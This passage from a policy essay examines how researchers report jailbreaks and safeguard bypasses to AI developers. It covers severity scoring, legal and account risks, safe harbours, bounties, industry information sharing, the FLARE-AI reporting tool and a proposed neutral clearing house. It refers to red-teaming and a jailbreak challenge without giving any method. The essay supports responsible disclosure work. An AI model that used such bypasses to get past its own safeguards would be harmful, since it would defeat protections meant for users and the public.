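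The sum of the scores sets a minimum, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Anthropic also assigns the scores, so the minimum is not a firm limit on understatement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert and developers to publish how often they overrule such experts.

Discoverability, the last of the four scores, could also give researchers an incentive to publish a bypass instead of reporting it confidentially. A bypass scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to discover or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and it gets the maximum score if it is already public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond, so a confidential report could get a lower priority than the same bypass posted on social media. Grading a confidential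 report as if the method were about to leak would remove the problem.

### Why researchers fear reporting

To test whether a model will produce something harmful, researchers usually have to ask for it, which breaks most developers' terms of use. If they report the result to the developer, they identify themselves to the company whose rules they broke, while posting it under a false name carries little risk. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accepted anonymous reports.

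The company could respond by closing the researcher's account or, in principle, by suing. The Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers need accounts to study these systems and that the companies can restrict those accounts. Losing an account could matter more than a remote chance of a lawsuit to someone whose next two papers depend on the same model.

Researchers who look for ordinary software flaws have somewhat better protection in the United States. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer misuse law. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it is less clear whether getting a chatbot to say something dangerous counts as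 security research.

Companies can fill part of this gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. Yet Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection and that their policies often discouraged outside testing. Both findings can hold because a safe harbour may cover only the research that the policy invites. Anthropic's promise in May 2026 applied to people who looked for vulnerabilities under a policy that excluded bypasses. The company also kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, and did not promise to keep testers' accounts open.

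HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing in advance. It is voluntary, so it helps researchers only with companies that sign up, and those are probably the least likely to sue.

Nobody seems to have measured how many reports this fear prevents. People seem willing to test models, at least when a company invites them. In one Anthropic challenge, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model, and four teams shared $55,000 (HackerOne, *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*). They had permission, a clear place to report and a chance of payment. The nine hacking-agent papers that used a bypass without mentioning a report may have been written without any of these, although some of the researchers probably never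 thought of looking.

### Newer ways to report

Several arrangements now try to solve parts of the problem. They differ most in what a researcher may publish.

| Arrangement | Who can report | Who receives the report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons bounties | Accepted applicants | The company | Secrecy agreement without an end date |
| Anthropic's cyber bypass programme | Anyone | Anthropic; researchers may also tell other affected companies | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
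| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other member companies | Confidential |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations the reporter chooses, though only a few take delivery so far | The reporter decides; the CERT/CC coordination centre can arrange disclosure and publish a notice |

Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the Fable 5 dispute. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programme pays nothing but requires no secrecy agreement. These terms are much better for an academic than those of the weapons bounty, but the programme covers only cybersecurity bypasses in Fable 5. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for bypass reports around the clock.

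Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cybersecurity because the government pressured it, not because the risk was greater. The timing supports them. But Anthropic may also have been more open because it sees less danger in publishing a cybersecurity bypass after a fix than in publishing one that reveals how to make a weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, addresses bypasses that work on several companies' models. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of bypasses and that the forum hopes to include other developers.

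This arrangement could spare a researcher from writing to six companies if the first one passes the report on. Sharing is voluntary, though, and the forum has not said how many bypasses its members exchanged or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. SpaceXAI isn't a member. Outsiders also have no role in the arrangement, so a researcher can't use it to find out which companies know about a bypass or when it would be safe to publish.

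FLARE-AI, the tool that produces one report for many recipients, leaves more control with the person reporting. It does not store reports centrally by default, and the reporter can download the finished report and choose where to send it. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which is hosted by Carnegie Mellon University. The university says CERT/CC's experts will review the report and, if it is serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice about it.

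Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, including several of the main developers. Researchers wanted short forms, while developers wanted details such as the model's version and whether someone had used it through a website or another product. FLARE-AI therefore requires six answers and allows up to 30. MIT estimates that without such a tool, reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

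When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly. Its creators have tested the form with researchers but have published no figures on how many people use it or whether companies respond faster. Such figures are rare. Anthropic keeps its running count for software flaws, but there seems to be no equivalent for bypasses that outsiders report to any AI developer.

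### Who controls publication

Critics of coordination argue that it gives companies power over research about their own products. In its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have "received written confirmation from us". The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. A company that grades the flaw, decides when it is fixed and approves publication can delay an embarrassing paper without refusing permission.

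Anthropic used to give other organisations 90 days before it disclosed a flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortened this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The policy generally doesn't cover flaws that outside researchers report to Anthropic.

The difference is partly defensible for safeguard bypasses, which are harder to fix completely than software flaws. But Anthropic's general bounty covers flaws in its own code and infrastructure, and it is hard to see why these need an open-ended wait when a volunteer maintainer gets 30 days.

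Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a neutral clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. Like Longpre and Appel's proposed centre, it would pass each report to every affected developer. It would also check who submits reports, grade each bypass by a common standard, notify the relevant government bodies and give the developers a deadline to respond. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish and receive credit, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how often bypasses occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

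A fixed deadline would shift power towards researchers because a company could no longer prevent publication by doing nothing. The clearing house's own record of when the company received a report would also weaken any legal incentive to ignore it. The clearing house could tell the public which companies hadn't fixed their models, though it couldn't force them to.

The deadline would be hardest to enforce for the most dangerous bypasses. No responsible organisation would publish a working method for getting weapons instructions just because a company missed a deadline, and the company would know that. The threat of publication would be more believable if the clearing house decided in advance what it would publish. At the deadline, it could announce that a bypass exists, which models it affects, how serious it is and whether the developer has blocked it, but withhold the prompts until they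 stop working. This would embarrass a slow company without giving attackers much help, though it would encourage some people to look for the bypass.

It would also be difficult to keep the clearing house independent. If developers pay for the bounties and help write the grading standard, they could threaten to leave when they dislike a decision. If they don't take part, the clearing house can still send them reports, but they may treat these as SpaceXAI seems to have treated Barton-Cooper's. A single organisation that holds unfixed bypasses for every major model would also be an obvious target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not keeping reports, but a clearing house that grades reports and enforces deadlines would have to keep them at least until the embargo ends.

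A clearing house would also help conferences. Reviewers currently have to take an author's word that a warning went to the right company before the paper became public. A dated receipt from the clearing house would let reviewers check this, and it would protect authors whose reports went unanswered. Authors could then meet a disclosure rule by reporting the flaw and waiting for the agreed period, whether or not the company replied.
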